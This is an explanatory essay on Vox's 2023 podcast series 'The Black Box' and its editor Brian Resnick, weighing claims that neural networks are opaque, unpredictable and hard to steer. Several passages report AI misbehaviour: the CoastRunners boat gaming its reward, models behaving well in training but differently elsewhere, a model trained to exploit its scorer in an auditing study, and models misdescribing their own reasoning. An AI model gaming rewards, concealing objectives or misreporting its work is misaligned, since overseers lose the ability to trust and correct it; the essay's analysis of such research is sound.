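# Unexplainable's 2023 "Black Box" series on AI, and Brian Resnick's part in it

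## Who made the series, who spoke in it and how it was received

*The Black Box* is a two-part audio series about artificial intelligence that ran in July 2023 on Unexplainable, a podcast from the American news site Vox about unanswered questions in science. The first episode, "Even AI's creators don't understand it", came out on 12 July and lasts 35 minutes. The second, "In AI we trust?", came out on 19 July and lasts 31 minutes. Noam Hassenfeld, one of the show's hosts, reported, produced and presented both episodes. Brian Resnick and Katherine Wells edited them.

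A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they do not understand. Hassenfeld applies the term to the programs behind products such as ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released the previous November. The first episode argues that even the people who build these programs cannot explain how they work. The second argues that companies and armies are starting to hand decisions to these programs anyway, and discusses what anyone could do about it.

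### Neural networks, parameters and training

The programs in question are neural networks, which consist of many simple, connected units. An automatic process sets the numbers that determine a network's behaviour, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable* describes data passing from layer to layer and undergoing a simple transformation at each step. The patterns in the "hidden" layers, between the input and output layers, often correspond to nothing a person would recognise.

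One unit on its own is easy to follow. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the results, adds one further number, and passes on the total. (In a common design it passes on zero if the total is negative.) Suppose a unit receives the inputs 2 and 3, and its own numbers are 0.5, −1 and 4. It computes

0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 3 + 4 = 2

and sends 2 to the next layer. The 0.5, the −1 and the 4 are the unit's parameters. The first two act as the strengths of its connections: a large one makes an input count for a lot, and a negative one makes the input push the total down.

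Training sets the network's parameters, which usually start out random. A training program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the one its designers wanted, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Suppose the unit above should have produced 3 instead of 2. The program moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on the total. Here the effects are in the ratio 2 to 3 to 1, because the inputs were 2 and 3 and the last parameter is added directly. A small step might raise the parameters by 0.04, 0.06 and 0.02, to 0.54, −0.94 and 4.02. With the same inputs, the unit now gives 2.28, which is closer to 3. The program then goes on to the next example.

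A large language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, takes in numbers that stand for pieces of text and outputs a probability for each piece that might come next. Training raises the probability of the piece that actually came next. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and no engineer chose any of them individually. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares the work to gardening, since a person can water a tomato plant and weed around it without knowing how the plant works.

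In the series' best-known line, the AI researcher Sam Bowman tells Hassenfeld that a look inside ChatGPT shows only "millions of numbers flipping around". The numbers that change are the values that the model's units send one another, while its parameters stay fixed as it answers a question. Anyone with access to the model can read all of these numbers, but Bowman's complaint is that it is hard to tell what they mean.

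### Resnick's part

Resnick is connected to the series through Unexplainable, which he co-created. According to Vox's author page, *Brian Resnick*, he also co-edited the show, helped guide its editorial direction, and presented his own stories on subjects from dark matter to love. He was also Vox's science and health editor.

Resnick shares the editing credit on The Black Box with Wells. On the first episode, which Vox later rebroadcast as Hassenfeld's *We don't know how AI works…* (2023), they had help from Byrd Pinkerton and Meradith Hoddinott, two of the show's other regulars. Serena Solin, Tien Nguyen and Mandy Nguyen checked its facts, Cristian Ayala mixed it, and Hassenfeld wrote the music. Resnick and Wells also edited the second episode, Hassenfeld's *The Black Box: In AI we trust?* (2023), with help from Hoddinott. Tien Nguyen was its only credited fact-checker, and Vince Fairchild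 mixed it with help from Ayala.

An editor on a narrative podcast typically works on a story's structure and script, and questions the reporter about its weak points. It is unclear from the credits how Resnick and Wells divided that work. Resnick does not speak in the second episode, and he does not appear to have published any view of his own about AI. None of the ten latest articles on his author page is about the subject; they deal with cicadas, solar eclipses, Atlantic currents and a photograph of a dress that people argued about online. The arguments of The Black Box are therefore best credited to Hassenfeld and the guests who make them. One can infer little from Resnick's credit beyond that he thought them fit to broadcast.

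Resnick's record helps explain why a show like this one would take up AI. He came to Vox from National Journal, where he wrote two cover stories for its weekly magazine, and had also written for The Atlantic and Popular Mechanics, according to Everything Hertz's *Brian Resnick*. At Vox he covered social and behavioural science, space, medicine and the environment, and much of that work shows an interest in what scientists do not know. Two academics interviewed him for Everything Hertz's *Science journalism (with Brian Resnick)* (2018), partly about science stories to which no one has the answer and partly about things he had changed his mind on. The American radio programme Science Friday lists him on a segment about how hard scientists find it to admit mistakes. For the website of Vox's *Unexplainable*, he wrote lists of ten open questions about the ocean, eleven about animals and seventeen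 about science at large.

Between November 2022 and July 2023, episodes of Vox's *Unexplainable* covered why people hiccup, whether animals grieve, how Earth got its water, and what the undeciphered symbols of the Indus Valley civilisation mean. Apart from the "Black Box" series, none was about AI. The show's mysteries are usually about nature or the distant past, and nobody is to blame for them. A chatbot is a product that a company deliberately built and sold, so it is stranger not to understand it. For the same reason, the second episode is also about whether people should use chatbots at all.

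Resnick has since left Vox, which now describes him as its former science and health editor and no longer lists him on the Unexplainable team. His author page does not name a later employer, and there seems to be no public record of a new job.

### The voices

Bowman speaks in the first episode. In 2023 he was a professor at New York University, where he ran an AI laboratory, and he also led a research group at Anthropic, which develops large language models. A month before the series, he was the guest on an episode of another podcast, Pushkin's *The Mystery at the Heart of ChatGPT* (2023), which shared the premise that nobody, including the people who build them, really understands what such models can do. Its introduction credited him with the paper *Eight Things to Know About Large Language Models*.

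Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, appears in both episodes. In the second, she does most of the talking before the mid-programme break, arguing that institutions will come to trust AI too much. After the break, the main speaker is Sigal Samuel, who wrote about AI and ethics for Vox. Samuel discusses possible remedies and favours slowing down. Hassenfeld disarmingly introduces Samuel as "about as confused as the rest of us here", which also gives listeners fair notice that they are hearing from an informed journalist rather than a specialist.

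The only AI researcher in the second episode is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who is heard in a recording of a talk at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, rather than in an interview with Hassenfeld. He describes an experiment from his earlier job at OpenAI, in which an AI that was supposed to learn a boat-racing video game found a way to score points without finishing the race. The episode also includes shorter clips. Matt Devost, a cybersecurity expert, talks for a few seconds about intelligence analysis in an extract from the radio programme On the Media, and an unnamed speaker talks about building systems for the military that people would bet their lives on. The other clips are news reports and lines from films.

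The circulating transcript of the second episode was generated automatically, so its spellings are unreliable for looking people up. It has "Amade" for Amodei, "Davos" for Devost, "Seagal" for Sigal and "Hadnott" for Hoddinott. The names of the four people whom Hassenfeld thanks at the end, but who are not heard in the episode, are also unreliable. "Jose Hernandez-Orreo" is probably José Hernández-Orallo, who works in Valencia on how to measure machine intelligence, and "Samir Rawashte" is probably Samir Rawashdeh, an engineer at the University of Michigan-Dearborn.

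Four named people speak at length, two AI researchers and two journalists. The host, also a journalist, makes much of the argument himself in narration. The first episode may have had other speakers, since its credits list its makers but not its guests. Both people Hassenfeld interviews in the second episode are colleagues from Vox. Both researchers worked for Anthropic, which sells AI systems and has always presented itself as unusually worried about them. A listener in 2023 could not tell from these two men how widely the rest of the field shared their view. What they say may still be true, but the series includes few people who might have objected, such as an academic who thinks the talk of mystery is overdone or an engineer who has put one of these systems to work and found it manageable. The names in the closing thanks suggest that Hassenfeld consulted a wider range of people than he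 put on air.

### Reception

The written version of the conversation with Bowman spread further than any other part of the project. Vox published it between the two episodes as Hassenfeld's *Even the scientists who build AI can't tell you how it works* (2023), with a subtitle taken from the interview: "We built it, we trained it, but we don't know what it's doing." By 17 July, a blogger who mostly posts travel pictures had copied the opening. Another blog reposted the first paragraphs without comment in March 2024.

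A more substantial response came in ArnoldIT's *When Wizards Flail* (18 July 2023), in which a technology blogger who goes by "dinobaby" made fun of the experts. The blogger wrote that investors were salivating over AI while its brightest specialists could not understand how it produced its output, and that a "cloud of unknowing" had settled over the "Land of Obfuscation". The joke is aimed at people who built something they admit they cannot explain. It depends on Bowman being right, and the blogger does not dispute the admission.

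Vox thought well enough of the series to run it again on Today, Explained, its daily news podcast. A 26-minute version of the first episode ran on 1 September 2023, and the second episode followed on 4 September. This brought the series to news listeners who might never choose a programme about scientific mysteries.

There is little other evidence of how the series was received. It seems to have drawn no formal review or sustained criticism. Vox calls Unexplainable an award-winning podcast but does not connect any award with The Black Box. On Podchaser, a directory where listeners can rate podcasts, the second episode had a single rating. The lack of criticism doesn't show that people agreed with the series, since critics seldom review individual podcast episodes, and the claim that nobody understands ChatGPT was already familiar by July 2023, with Bowman having made it to Pushkin's listeners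 in June.

### Good Robot

Unexplainable returned to AI at greater length in 2025 with Good Robot, a series it made with Future Perfect, another section of Vox. On 5 March, Vox (2025) announced that the four episodes would run over two weeks from 12 March. Julia Longoria, an audio journalist who was joining Unexplainable as a permanent co-host, presented the series. The podcast was still releasing new episodes in May 2026, with Hassenfeld and Longoria both on the team.

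Hassenfeld had asked how AI systems work and whether anyone can steer them, while Longoria, in Good Robot twenty months later, asked about the people who make them. Good Robot follows the rise of AI through the ideologies of its builders and looks at both the hype and the fears, to help listeners work out what AI means for their own lives. It also takes up a question listeners may have had after The Black Box, which is why anyone would go on building something they could not explain.

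## The claim that nobody understands how neural networks work

The first episode bases its argument on two programs, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Deep Blue's makers could account for everything it did. According to OODA Loop, a technology news site, it evaluated 200 million positions a second and chose its moves by simulating up to 12 moves ahead, using a procedure its programmers had written. In *Even the scientists who build AI can't tell you how it works*, Bowman says that an engineer can describe any piece of Deep Blue's code in a few sentences, such as by saying that it works out how the next seven moves might go.

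AlphaGo's programmers did not write rules for good play. According to Founding Fuel, a business publication, the program trained on more than 30 million moves by expert players and then played millions of games against itself. Its 37th move in the second game against Lee was so unusual that Go players still discuss it. Been Kim, an interpretability researcher, said in the talk *Alignment and Interpretability* that people still don't quite understand the move, though pages of detailed analysis might explain it in retrospect.

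The contrast with Deep Blue is clearer for AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that taught itself the same game, chess. The New Atlantis, an American magazine about technology and society, reports that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called parts of AlphaZero's decision-making a "black box", including how it values a rook against a knight. Deep Blue's engineers could look up how their program valued those pieces. Only part of AlphaGo and AlphaZero is opaque. Both search ahead through possible moves using a method that their designers wrote and understand. The opaque part is the neural network that estimates which moves deserve attention and who is winning.

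ChatGPT has no hand-written search of this kind, so almost everything interesting about it happens inside the network. Bowman describes its training in two stages. First comes next-word prediction, which takes months and millions of dollars' worth of computer time and produces what he calls "a really fancy autocomplete tool". Such a tool is a poor assistant. As Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, explains, it tends to continue an instruction when it should follow it. Someone who types "Write a poem about autumn" might get a second homework question back. The next stage is reinforcement learning. Test users chat with the model and vote its responses up or down, and the training program makes the responses they liked more probable. (Developers usually also train another network to predict the votes, because people are slow and expensive.)

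Hassenfeld asks how anyone could build such a system without understanding it. Bowman compares it to growing a decorative hedge, which makes much the same point as Wattenberg's tomato plant. The hedge analogy also covers the second stage of training, since gardeners clip a hedge into the shape they want, which changes its outline but not its biology.

### Explaining, forecasting and steering

"We don't know how it works" can mean that nobody can explain the computation inside a network, that nobody can predict what a larger network will be able to do, or that nobody can reliably steer a network's behaviour. Bowman believes all three claims, and the series moves freely between them, though each needs different evidence.

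Bowman tells Hassenfeld that "with only the tiniest of exceptions" researchers cannot say which concepts or rules of reasoning a model is using. His paper describes some exceptions. Models that learn a board game only from lists of moves form an internal record of the state of the board, and models' internal representations of colour words closely match the facts of human colour vision. But as of early 2023, Bowman found no technique that could satisfactorily set out the knowledge, reasoning or goals behind a given output. Several methods that had seemed to offer insight had turned out to be badly misleading. Models' explanations of their own answers were also unreliable.

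Researchers can forecast a large model's average error at predicting text much better than they can forecast its skills. Scaling laws are statistical trends that relate this error to the model's size, its training data and the computation used to train it. OpenAI used such a trend to forecast GPT-4's error from small models that together took about 0.1% of the resources. But researchers can't tell from the trend which skills will come with the lower error. They seem to have discovered only after training GPT-3 that it could pick up practical tasks from a handful of examples, and it had been in public use for months before they found that it did better on hard problems when it wrote out its reasoning. Bowman therefore writes that a laboratory paying for a bigger model is "buying a mystery box". Professional forecasters also did badly in a summer 2021 competition that offered them expert advice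 and cash prizes to predict the best scores on two tasks over the next four years. Within a year, the results had passed their consensus forecast for 2024.

Bowman's most alarming example of an unplanned skill concerns GPT-4. He says that when OpenAI first trained it, the model could do "a decent job" of guiding a layperson through building a biological weapons lab, and that the company then spent months dealing with this. According to the system card OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023, testers found that the model could gather public but hard-to-find information and explain it in terms a non-specialist could follow. They also found many answers vague, impractical or wrong, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 alone would not be enough for someone to make such a weapon. Bowman is right about the long clean-up, since the model had finished training the previous August. Nathan Labenz, an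 outside tester, recalled in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg* that the early version would do anything a user asked, with basically no refusals. But Bowman makes the skill sound greater than OpenAI does. It is also a weaker example of unpredictability than it first appears, because a model trained on much of the web is bound to absorb some of its dangerous material.

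Bowman says developers can "nudge" a model but learn whether the nudge worked only by releasing the model and watching. His paper covers three kinds of nudge: writing a suitable prompt, training on human demonstrations, and reinforcement learning. None of them guarantees good behaviour in every plausible situation. He thinks larger models are easier to steer in one respect, because they understand human concepts better and so learn more readily what their trainers mean. But he thinks they are also better at recognising the circumstances of their training, which makes steering harder because they may behave well there and differently elsewhere. Microsoft tested its Bing chatbot extensively before launching it in early 2023, and it still produced bizarre and manipulative replies.

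Researchers can have one of these abilities without the others. They can use scaling laws to forecast without explaining anything, and people trained dogs for thousands of years before anyone studied neurons. Hassenfeld partly accepts this. Early in the second episode of *The Black Box*, he grants that engineers don't always understand their inventions at first, but says that AI differs because researchers often can't predict or steer the result. His concern there is prediction and steering, although the series' most quoted line, about the numbers flipping around, is about explanation. Later in the episode he says that the difficulty of explaining an AI's decisions "makes it difficult to predict what it'll do". That doesn't necessarily follow, since people predict their colleagues' behavior fairly well without scanning their brains. An explanation would matter most in situations unlike any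 the developers had tested.

### Twenty-two parameters each

Bowman also argues from the network's size. Even if a researcher could make sense of a piece of it by staring at it for a few hours, he says, it would take every person on Earth to get through the whole thing. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, divided among 8 billion people, come to about 22 each. Anyone could read that many numbers aloud in a minute or two, but making sense of them would be much harder.

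Nobody would have learned anything by the end of that minute, because a parameter means little on its own. The meaning of a connection strength of −1 depends on what its input represents, which depends on the parameters in earlier layers. If the 8 billion readers looked at pairs of parameters instead, they would have about 15 billion trillion pairs to check, or 1.9 trillion each. At one pair a second, this would take them about 60,000 years. Most of those pairs barely affect each other, but nobody knows in advance which ones to skip, and many effects involve thousands of parameters at once.

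The computer scientist Jason Yosinski made a similar point to Nautilus about AlexNet, an earlier network that sorts photographs. He said that to claim some understanding of it, a person would need some understanding of its 60 million numbers, or parameters. GPT-3 has nearly 3,000 times as many. Networks this large can't be explained parameter by parameter, and Bowman is justified in writing that any precise account would be too complex for a human to grasp. But a network's size doesn't settle whether a simpler, approximate account exists. Physicists, for example, understand the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

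### The objection that people do know how they work

Many programmers think it is silly to call neural networks mysterious. People wrote the code that trains a language model and chose the arrangement of its layers. Every operation it performs is ordinary arithmetic, and a person with enough time and paper could work out its next word by hand. The Wolfram Institute's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* explains the steps in plain language. Networks are in one respect much easier to study than brains, because a researcher can record every unit, change any of them, and run the same input again, which no neuroscientist can do with a person. Bowman says that networks may be even harder to interpret than brains, because people have no intuitions about them, but he does not mention this advantage.

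All of that is true, but it concerns only the arithmetic. As the forum post *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* points out, researchers understand the training process and the architecture but do not know which algorithms the trained model carries out. For example, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 and 20 give 7. They could read all its parameters from the start, but it took a lot of analysis to discover that the network was turning each number into an angle and combining the angles with trigonometric identities, much like adding hours on a clock face. Their success also shows that researchers can discover a network's method, at least when the network is tiny.

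Researchers also do not know why training works so well, a gap the objection does not address. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review (2024) that a model that has learned to do maths problems in English can, after training on some French literature, do them in French. He does not think statistics can account for this. Even the Wolfram explainer describes a similar puzzle. If ChatGPT always picks the most probable next word, its essays come out flat and repetitive, and occasionally picking a less probable word at random improves them. Wolfram calls this "voodoo" and hopes for a scientific account one day.

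Both researchers in the series worked at Anthropic, but people at other companies have made the same admission. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page by campaigners who want AI development stopped, Sam Altman of OpenAI acknowledged the lack of understanding in 2024, and Hassabis did so in 2025. The page also reports that Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, claimed the opposite at a US Senate forum and later conceded, when pressed, that this wasn't true, and that John Carmack, a well-known programmer who had signed a statement making the same claim, said he hadn't proofread it.

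### Do new abilities really appear suddenly?

Bowman relies heavily on *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Tay and colleagues, for his evidence on forecasting. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their charts show scores that stay near chance as models grow and then rise sharply.

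Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps mostly come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It will get 5 × (1 − *p*) digits wrong on average, but it will get the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. If *p* rises in equal steps as models grow, the two measures look quite different:

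| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |

The middle column falls by exactly one digit at each step, while the last column stays close to zero and then leaps. (Real models' errors aren't independent, as the three authors admit, but the approximation fits the published curves quite well.)

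"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability between smaller and larger models come from the way answers are scored. GPT-3 models of different sizes multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When the scoring counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps gave way to steady improvement. When the scoring stayed strict but the test included many more problems, even the small models did better than chance. The paper also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

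This is strong evidence against many of the published jumps, but not all of them. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty, however the task is scored. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly suggests that a claim of emergence is more convincing if it survives changes to the scoring rule, the selection of questions and the prompt, and if researchers can find a new mechanism inside the larger model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness as contested.

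Bowman's argument depends less on whether the jumps are real than on whether anyone can predict them. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so someone who needs the right answer will see a jump even if accuracy on each digit improved smoothly. A forecaster who had tracked the digits could have predicted the jump, but would have needed to know which skill to track, and nobody was tracking written-out reasoning before GPT-3. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo returned to the problem with other colleagues in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They argue that a model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probability it gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one, and that the probabilities of the wrong options fluctuate in ways that are hard to extrapolate. So the critics of emergence ended up close to Bowman's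 view that capabilities are hard to forecast, although they had weakened some of his evidence for it.

### Interpretability since 2023

Bowman told Hassenfeld that researchers were trying both to interpret existing networks and to design new ones whose parts have clear meanings from the start. He thought both were extremely hard and did not believe either was making "critically fast progress". Most of the well-known work since then has been on existing networks. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, which Warwick Business School describes as an attempt to identify what a network represents and map out exactly what it computes.

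The most impressive results of 2025 came from a method called circuit tracing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They trained a substitute network to imitate parts of it, using 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at a time. Features tend to stand for something a person can name, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found features for Texas and then for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This is much better evidence than a plausible diagram because it shows that the model was using the step they had identified.

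They also looked at how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the total while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. This supports Bowman's warning about models' explanations of themselves. Lindsey and colleagues found their method of analysis satisfying on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours, which is close to Bowman's picture of people staring at pieces of the network.

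Google DeepMind had more discouraging results with sparse autoencoders, an older technique in the same family. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal values as a combination of a few features from a long list. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), by DeepMind's interpretability team, tested these features on the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including ones phrased unlike those in the training examples. It compared them with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's raw internal values. The probe was nearly perfect on the unfamiliar requests, and the detectors that relied on a few features did distinctly worse. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The probe's success added little to anyone's understanding of the model, because a probe can detect harmful intent without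 explaining how the model represents it.

Sparse autoencoders did better in an experiment at Anthropic that same month. Samuel Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and sparse autoencoders were among the tools they used. The team that failed could chat with the model but couldn't see its internal values or training data. Since the successful teams had the training data as well, the experiment doesn't show how much seeing the internal values helped by itself.

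Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of a large model researchers can explain. They can explain some tiny networks almost completely, and can partly explain how a large model reached some of its answers to short prompts. They cannot list what a large model has learned or determine its goals. "The tiniest of exceptions" is therefore out of date, but Bowman's judgment about the pace looks right, because the models have become far more capable. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every leading AI company had a team trying to work out what its own AI was doing by September 2026, and the companies were still unsure of the real risks.

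In the second episode, Samuel wonders whether this is more than a temporary backlog. She says the complexity of these systems lets them tell people things they could not easily find out for themselves, so there may be "something almost inherent" about opacity in a system much more powerful than a human brain. A milder version of the idea is common. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), who writes about technology and business, notes that simple models are easier to understand but may be less accurate than deep neural networks. By contrast, a researcher quoted in SUFE's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* maintains that even the biggest and deepest network can be interpretable.

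The evidence so far does not settle the question, but it suggests that some opacity has little to do with a system's power. The network that adds with angles could only do simple arithmetic, yet it was baffling until Nanda and colleagues worked out its method. It was hard to understand because training rewards correct answers whether or not the method is legible. Samuel could still be right about the most capable systems, whose methods may be too intricate for anyone to hold in mind even after researchers find them.

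## The case that opaque systems will be trusted too far

The second episode of *The Black Box* opens with film villains, among them HAL from *2001* and the Terminator. Hassenfeld then sets them aside. He thinks the likeliest catastrophe has less to do with a superintelligent machine turning on people than with people relying on AI in more and more ways. Piper says that all this comes before anyone considers an AI that is deliberately adversarial. The argument therefore has to work even if no AI ever wishes anyone harm. It goes roughly like this:

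1. Training often produces solutions that a system's designers did not foresee, and some of these are harmful.
2. Nobody can see why an opaque system produced a given solution, so people struggle to tell the harmful ones from the good ones.
3. Savings, competition and the hope of new ideas push companies and armies to let such systems make decisions anyway.
4. Some institutions will therefore act on harmful solutions, and may not notice until they have done serious damage.

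AI is cheap, at least while investors subsidise it, so a company with thousands of applicants to screen or salaries to set can save money by giving the job to AI. Companies that keep paying people to do this work may lose business to cheaper rivals. Piper thinks armies feel a similar pressure, since nobody wants to fight on horses when the other side has guns. AI also sometimes finds things people would not. The US Department of Defense hopes for systems that act more like colleagues than tools, and is studying whether AI could help soldiers decide which casualties to treat first.

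Piper imagines that an AI's recommendations work out well at first. People start to follow even the ones that look wrong, because they assume the AI has seen something they missed, as happened with AlphaGo's strange moves. A good record can mislead them. If one recommendation in 100 were disastrous, a company that had followed 50 of them would still have a 61% chance of having avoided disaster (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). Its record would also be weak evidence about situations that had not yet come up.

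Piper's point about cost doesn't depend on trust, though the episode combines the two. She says that companies may know about the risks and still consider AI "a good business trade-off". A company that knowingly uses a crude algorithm to choose whom to fire has decided that the savings are worth some harm to other people, and a clearer view of the algorithm's workings might not change that decision.

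### The boat that never finished the race

The main example of an unforeseen solution comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that Amodei and his colleague Jack Clark described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had included it in an internal set of racing tests for programs trained by reinforcement learning. Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced.

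The program steering the boat found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared shortly after a boat knocked them over. It steered in a large circle, timed to hit the targets each time they came back. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than any boat could have scored by completing the course normally. As an invented example, suppose a course had 60 targets and took three minutes. A perfect run would hit 60 targets, while a boat that knocked over three every seven and a half seconds would hit 72 in the same time.

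This is a misspecified reward, a training score that a program can raise by doing things its designers did not want. Hassenfeld uses it to introduce the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI to do what its designers want in the way they want. Amodei says in his talk that the program did nothing wrong mathematically, because he had asked it for the most points. He adds that nobody would want a passenger ferry to behave like that.

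Clark and Amodei saw the fault by watching the boat and explained it from the game's scoring rules, so they did not need to look inside the network. Designers can also fix such a fault by changing the rules. DeepMind (2020) points out that rewarding a program for steps along the way can change which strategy is best, unless the extra reward is "potential-based". Roughly, this means that the boat would earn points for moving forward along the course and lose the same number for moving back, so a full circle would earn it nothing.

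### Four examples from outside games

Amazon's hiring tool went wrong because of its data. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported the story for Reuters, citing five people who knew the project. Amazon's team built 500 models for different jobs and locations and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from ten years of past résumés, most of them from men. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

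Hassenfeld says that Amazon only tested the tool and never used it in the real world. This is close to Amazon's statement that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. But Dastin's sources said that recruiters did look at its recommendations, though they never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute this. Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, almost at random, and executives lost hope in it, which makes it an awkward example of excessive trust.

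The episode is least accurate about Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Hassenfeld says that Uber had not included jaywalkers in its cars' training data. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the software's design, and their account of the crash does not mention missing training data. The software could recognise pedestrians, but its designers had not allowed for people who crossed away from a crosswalk.

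The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the label changed it ignored her earlier positions. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then, as designed, delayed braking for a second in case of a false alarm. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

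Much of this came from design choices that Uber's engineers had made and could explain, so the crash is weak evidence about opacity and much better evidence for Piper's argument about reliance. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip, and an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin responding. She had already completed the route 73 times with the software in control. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras that faced the operators. The investigators call her behaviour a typical effect of "automation complacency", and note that people get worse at catching a system's failures when it seldom fails.

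In 2015, Google's photo app labelled two Black people as gorillas. Hassenfeld reports a suggestion by former Google employees that the company may not have included enough Black people in its training data, and he is right to keep the "may". Whatever the cause, nobody needed to inspect the network to find the mistake, because it appeared on a user's screen.

The Libyan example is the most uncertain. Hassenfeld says that a UN panel determined in 2021 that an autonomous Turkish drone may have killed soldiers without a human controlling it or ordering it to fire. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for the International Committee of the Red Cross, reproduces the panel's words and an article about them from The Verge. According to the panel, forces allied to the Libyan government attacked retreating convoys with drones or with autonomous weapons such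 as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say outright that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone while unsupervised.

Even the name for the weapon is in doubt. The same UN Security Council report (2021) lists the Kargu-2 among arms transfers as a "loitering munition", a weapon that waits over an area until it finds a target. Israel developed a loitering munition in the 1980s. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst quoted in The Verge's article, said that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether it is flying itself or a person is flying it. A record of who or what chose the targets is missing, and a perfect understanding of neural networks would not supply it.

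### What opacity adds

None of the five examples clearly shows opacity causing harm. People found the faults in the boat, the hiring tool and the photo app by looking at what the systems did. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* nevertheless treats the Amazon case as a transparency problem, which is partly right. Amazon made its tool neutral towards the terms it knew about, but could not be sure the models wouldn't find other ways to discriminate. Few testers would have thought to check the word "executed". Tests find the faults that people look for, plus a few obvious ones. If Amazon had known how its models ranked people, it might have found the other faults.

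Opacity probably matters most when a system gives advice. A recommendation may look strange because it is brilliant or because it exploits a gap in the instructions, and a manager who cannot see the reasons for it may be unable to tell which. In Go, the result settles the question within hours. A bad hiring policy could run for years, and critics told Dastin that rejected candidates might never know an employer had used AI. This supports a narrower version of the series' argument, that opacity removes one way of catching bad solutions, though it doesn't produce them. That loss is serious where the results are slow to appear or hard to see.

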